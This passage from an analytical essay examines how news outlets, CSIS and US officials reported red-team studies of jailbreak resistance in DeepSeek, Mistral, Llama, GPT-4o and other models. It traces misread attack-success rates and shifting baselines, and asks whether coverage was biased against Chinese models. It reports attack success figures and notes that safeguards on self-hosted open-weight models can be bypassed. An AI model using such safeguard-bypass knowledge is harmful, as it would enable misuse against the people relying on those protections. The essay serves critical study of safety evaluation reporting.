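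Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models* gave Mistral's rate and then Qwen's, which it said "wasn't far behind", but omitted Llama's, which was slightly higher than Qwen's. This makes Qwen, a Chinese model, appear to have the second-highest rate when it had the third-highest. The omission may have started with Cisco, because a sentence VentureBeat quotes from the study also gives the rates for Qwen and Mistral but not for Llama.

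| Article | Study | Model in headline | Country of worst model in text | Close results given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyos | January | DeepSeek | Yes | None |
| Gizmodo | January | DeepSeek | Yes | Llama |
| Tangermann | January | DeepSeek | Yes | Llama |
| TechRadar | January | DeepSeek | No | Llama; GPT-4o under a wrong name |
| SecurityWeek | January | DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Gemini | Yes | Only a range |
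| Tom's Guide | January | DeepSeek | No | None |
| ITPro | January | DeepSeek | Yes | Llama, GPT-4o |
| ITPro | November | None | No | None |
| Computer Weekly | November | None | No | None |
| VentureBeat | November | None | No | Qwen |
| Help Net Security | November | None | No | None |
| Hackread | November | None | No | Qwen |
| Infosecurity Magazine | November | None | No | None |

DeepSeek was in all seven January headlines, while Mistral was in none of the six from November. Five of the January articles said that DeepSeek was Chinese, but no November article said that Mistral was French.

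A headline can also be harsher than the article under it. The headline on Fisher's article said that Cisco's researchers "shred" DeepSeek, but Fisher acknowledged in the article that R1 "did not perform considerably worse" than Llama and GPT-4o.

### Whether the difference shows bias

The headlines differed too much for it to be a coincidence, but the two studies differed in more than the nationality of the worst model. Cisco's January post focused on one model and included five others for comparison, while the November paper ranked eight and said in its abstract that all of them had pervasive vulnerabilities. Journalists mostly kept the focus Cisco had chosen.

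R1 was also the bigger story. Cisco wrote that DeepSeek had dominated the previous week's headlines, and TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* reported about 12 million downloads of DeepSeek's chatbot in two days. Mistral Large-2 was 15 months old when Cisco published its result. An editor who wanted readers would have put DeepSeek in the headline in January and left Mistral out in November, regardless of their view of China.

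The November articles provide a partial check, because DeepSeek and Alibaba were also in that study and both had models among the four weakest. Journalists who wanted to single out Chinese models could have cited Qwen's 86.18%, but none of the six headlines mentioned either company, and none of the articles described either as Chinese. Hackread mentioned China only to say that GLM models are popular there. ITPro's subheading listed Meta, OpenAI, Google and Mistral as the developers whose models had serious flaws, and left out the Chinese developers.

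Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, usually doesn't name the chatbots in its rankings but made an exception for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's result was therefore public while its competitors' results stayed anonymous. This was unequal treatment, but the stated reason was that DeepSeek was a new entrant, not that it was Chinese.

Coverage of Cisco's May 2026 study of 15 closed models gives some idea of how the press treats Western failures, since all the developers were American. The headlines were harsh. Help Net Security's included "Frontier AI models collapse", though "collapse" came from the title of Cisco's study, and SiliconANGLE's was *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Both articles reported that attacks succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, the worst result, and about 73% of the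 time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

But Grok wasn't in either headline, just as Mistral hadn't been in November. This fits the simpler explanation that editors name the model when a study is about only one and refer to models in general when it covers many. Distinguishing that habit from bias would require a widely reported ranking in which a Chinese model came last, or a study of Llama or Grok alone that was as prominent as Cisco's January test. The charge of bias would be much stronger if editors then put the Chinese model in the headline, or treated the American one more mildly than R1.

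The mistakes in the news coverage do not consistently favour one country. In January, ITPro misprinted Claude's attack success rate as 26%, which made an American model look better than it was. In November, it made two errors that made American models look worse. It wrote that models such as Llama had shown the highest susceptibility to multi-turn attacks, when Mistral had, and it gave Gemma one of the two highest single-turn rates, when Gemma ranked fourth.

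Infosecurity Magazine said that success rates could exceed 90% "against most tested defenses", but only one of the eight models, Mistral, exceeded 90%. VentureBeat wrote that attack success climbed from 13% to 92%, but 13% was the average of all eight models for single prompts, while 92% was Mistral's rate for conversations. The eight-model average for conversations was 64%. These errors exaggerated the weakness of both Chinese and Western models, and haste is a better explanation for them than hostility to China.

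Thirteen articles, nearly all from the technology press, can illustrate how journalists behave but cannot establish a general pattern. A systematic study would have to collect coverage of many safety tests, compare articles about similar kinds of test, and account for how famous each model was at the time. Still, DeepSeek's failure probably reached many more ordinary readers than Mistral's did. Fortune, Gizmodo, Futurism and Tom's Guide, which all have a general readership, covered R1's failure, while the November articles came mainly from publications for people who work in computing or security.

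### The error in the CSIS commentary

The clearest error is in a policy paper from CSIS, an American think tank. CSIS correctly reported that R1 failed to block any of Cisco's harmful prompts. It then wrote that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" and that Gemini blocked 64%, but those are the rates at which attacks on the two models succeeded.

| Model | ASR in Cisco's test | Requests actually blocked | Requests blocked according to CSIS |
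|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 36% | 64% |

The mistake turns a gap of 14 percentage points between R1 and GPT-4o into one of 86. It also reverses the order of the American models, since Gemini resisted attacks better than GPT-4o. ITPro had already reported both figures as attack success rates, and Cisco's post rules out the other reading. If the chart had shown the share of requests blocked, R1 would have blocked all of them and o1-preview only 26%, but Cisco wrote that o1 blocked most attacks.

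CSIS left out Llama, whose 96% result might have revealed the mistake. Misread the same way, that figure would have meant that Meta's Llama blocked almost everything and did better than every other model in the test.

An April 2026 copy of the commentary shows no correction. The error matters more than it would in a news article because CSIS recommends that President Trump ban DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok. It supports this partly by claiming that DeepSeek lets criminals do things that Western models "still largely prevent". In Cisco's test, however, GPT-4o blocked seven of 50 attacks and Llama blocked two.

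Even with corrected figures, there would still be a case for a ban. CSIS also argues that DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that criminals already use the model to produce malware that steals passwords. But the data argument applies to DeepSeek's own app and website. A company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't send its customers' messages to DeepSeek, so the case for banning that use depends much more on the safety results.

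CSIS also suggests that other governments could ban any AI model that fails to take safety into account. If they judged this by resistance to jailbreaks in Cisco's test, it would be hard to justify banning R1 but not Llama. CSIS would have missed this problem because it compared DeepSeek only with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also presented users' ability to change the model's safety mechanisms as a feature of DeepSeek's design, although anyone who downloads Llama can do the same.

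CSIS treated a weakness that DeepSeek shared with an American model as a reason to ban DeepSeek, which comes closer to a double standard than anything in the news coverage. CSIS may simply have misread the chart. But a mistake is easy to miss when it fits what everyone involved already believes, and someone would probably have double-checked a claim that GPT-4o was almost as weak as DeepSeek.

### How "11 times more likely" lost its baseline

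CSIS claimed that criminals are 11 times as likely to exploit DeepSeek as other AI models, but did not name the models compared. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) by Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security. The report found that R1 was 11 times as likely to produce harmful output as OpenAI's o1, a single closed model.

The choice of o1 as the comparison model makes a large difference. In Cisco's test, attacks succeeded 3.8 times as often against R1 as against o1-preview, but only about 1.2 times as often as against GPT-4o. Enkrypt AI used a different comparison model for each of its ratios: o1 for harmful output, GPT-4o for toxicity and Claude 3 Opus for bias. Those ratios don't show how R1 compares with AI models in general.

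The claim also changed in another way. Enkrypt AI tested what R1 would write, and the harmful content the company reported included hate speech and self-harm material as well as criminal content. A laboratory test doesn't show how likely criminals are to use a model, which also depends on its price, its abilities and what other tools they can get.

TechRadar's article about Enkrypt AI's research already contained both changes and uses the same words as CSIS about cybercriminals and other AI models. CSIS may have taken the claim from there or from another article with the same wording. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* kept the baseline, reporting that R1 was 11 times as likely to generate harmful output "compared with OpenAI O1".

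### What officials said about CAISI's evaluation

In September 2025, NIST wrote that the weaknesses CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion from the tests, about "adversary AI" and the danger of relying on foreign models.

CAISI had tested three models from DeepSeek and none from Mistral or the Emirati developer of Falcon, which are also foreign. Its findings on jailbreaks and hijacking support a strong warning about DeepSeek, but not one about foreign AI in general. Lutnick's conclusion would apply to a French model with excellent safety results but not to an American model with terrible ones.

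Tom's Hardware quotes a social media post in which Lutnick went further, writing that "allowing our adversaries to control AI" would put American security at serious risk. A jailbreak test can't establish who controls a model. In one respect, an American hospital that downloads DeepSeek's weights has more control over its copy than it would have over GPT-5, because DeepSeek can't change or withdraw that copy.

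Some of the press repeated the official version. MeriTalk opened its article by saying the evaluation revealed that the United States was outperforming China, although the evaluation covered only one Chinese company. Ticong quoted Lutnick's conclusion before explaining how CAISI had run its tests. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices and for future laws against harmful AI from foreign adversaries. It also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, who compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids".

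CAISI's 2026 assessments use much plainer language. CAISI described GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed", and said in its summary that the model appeared "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It also noted there that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. NIST's 2025 announcement did not include this caveat, which readers need to interpret the results fairly because it applies to gpt-oss and Llama as much as to GLM-5.2.

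The tone became milder partly because the results improved. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, so the harsh language of 2025 would have been hard to justify. But UK AISI and CAISI were just as restrained when they reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed, and they did not extend that finding to Chinese or foreign models in general.

It is more useful to compare Lutnick's conclusion with the key findings in NIST's 2025 announcement than with these technical summaries, since his conclusion and those findings describe the same tests. Even then, the findings named the models and mostly gave figures. A cabinet secretary and a testing team write for different purposes, so it would be unfair to conclude from the contrast between Lutnick's words and the summaries that CAISI's researchers had become less biased.

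CAISI's instructions stayed the same after the wording became plainer. Under its new name, the centre must still assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems. NIST's list of the centre's announcements includes an entry about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, so the apparent halt in publications about specific models after July was not complete. The entry opens with the company's name and the release date, much like the one for GLM-5.2.
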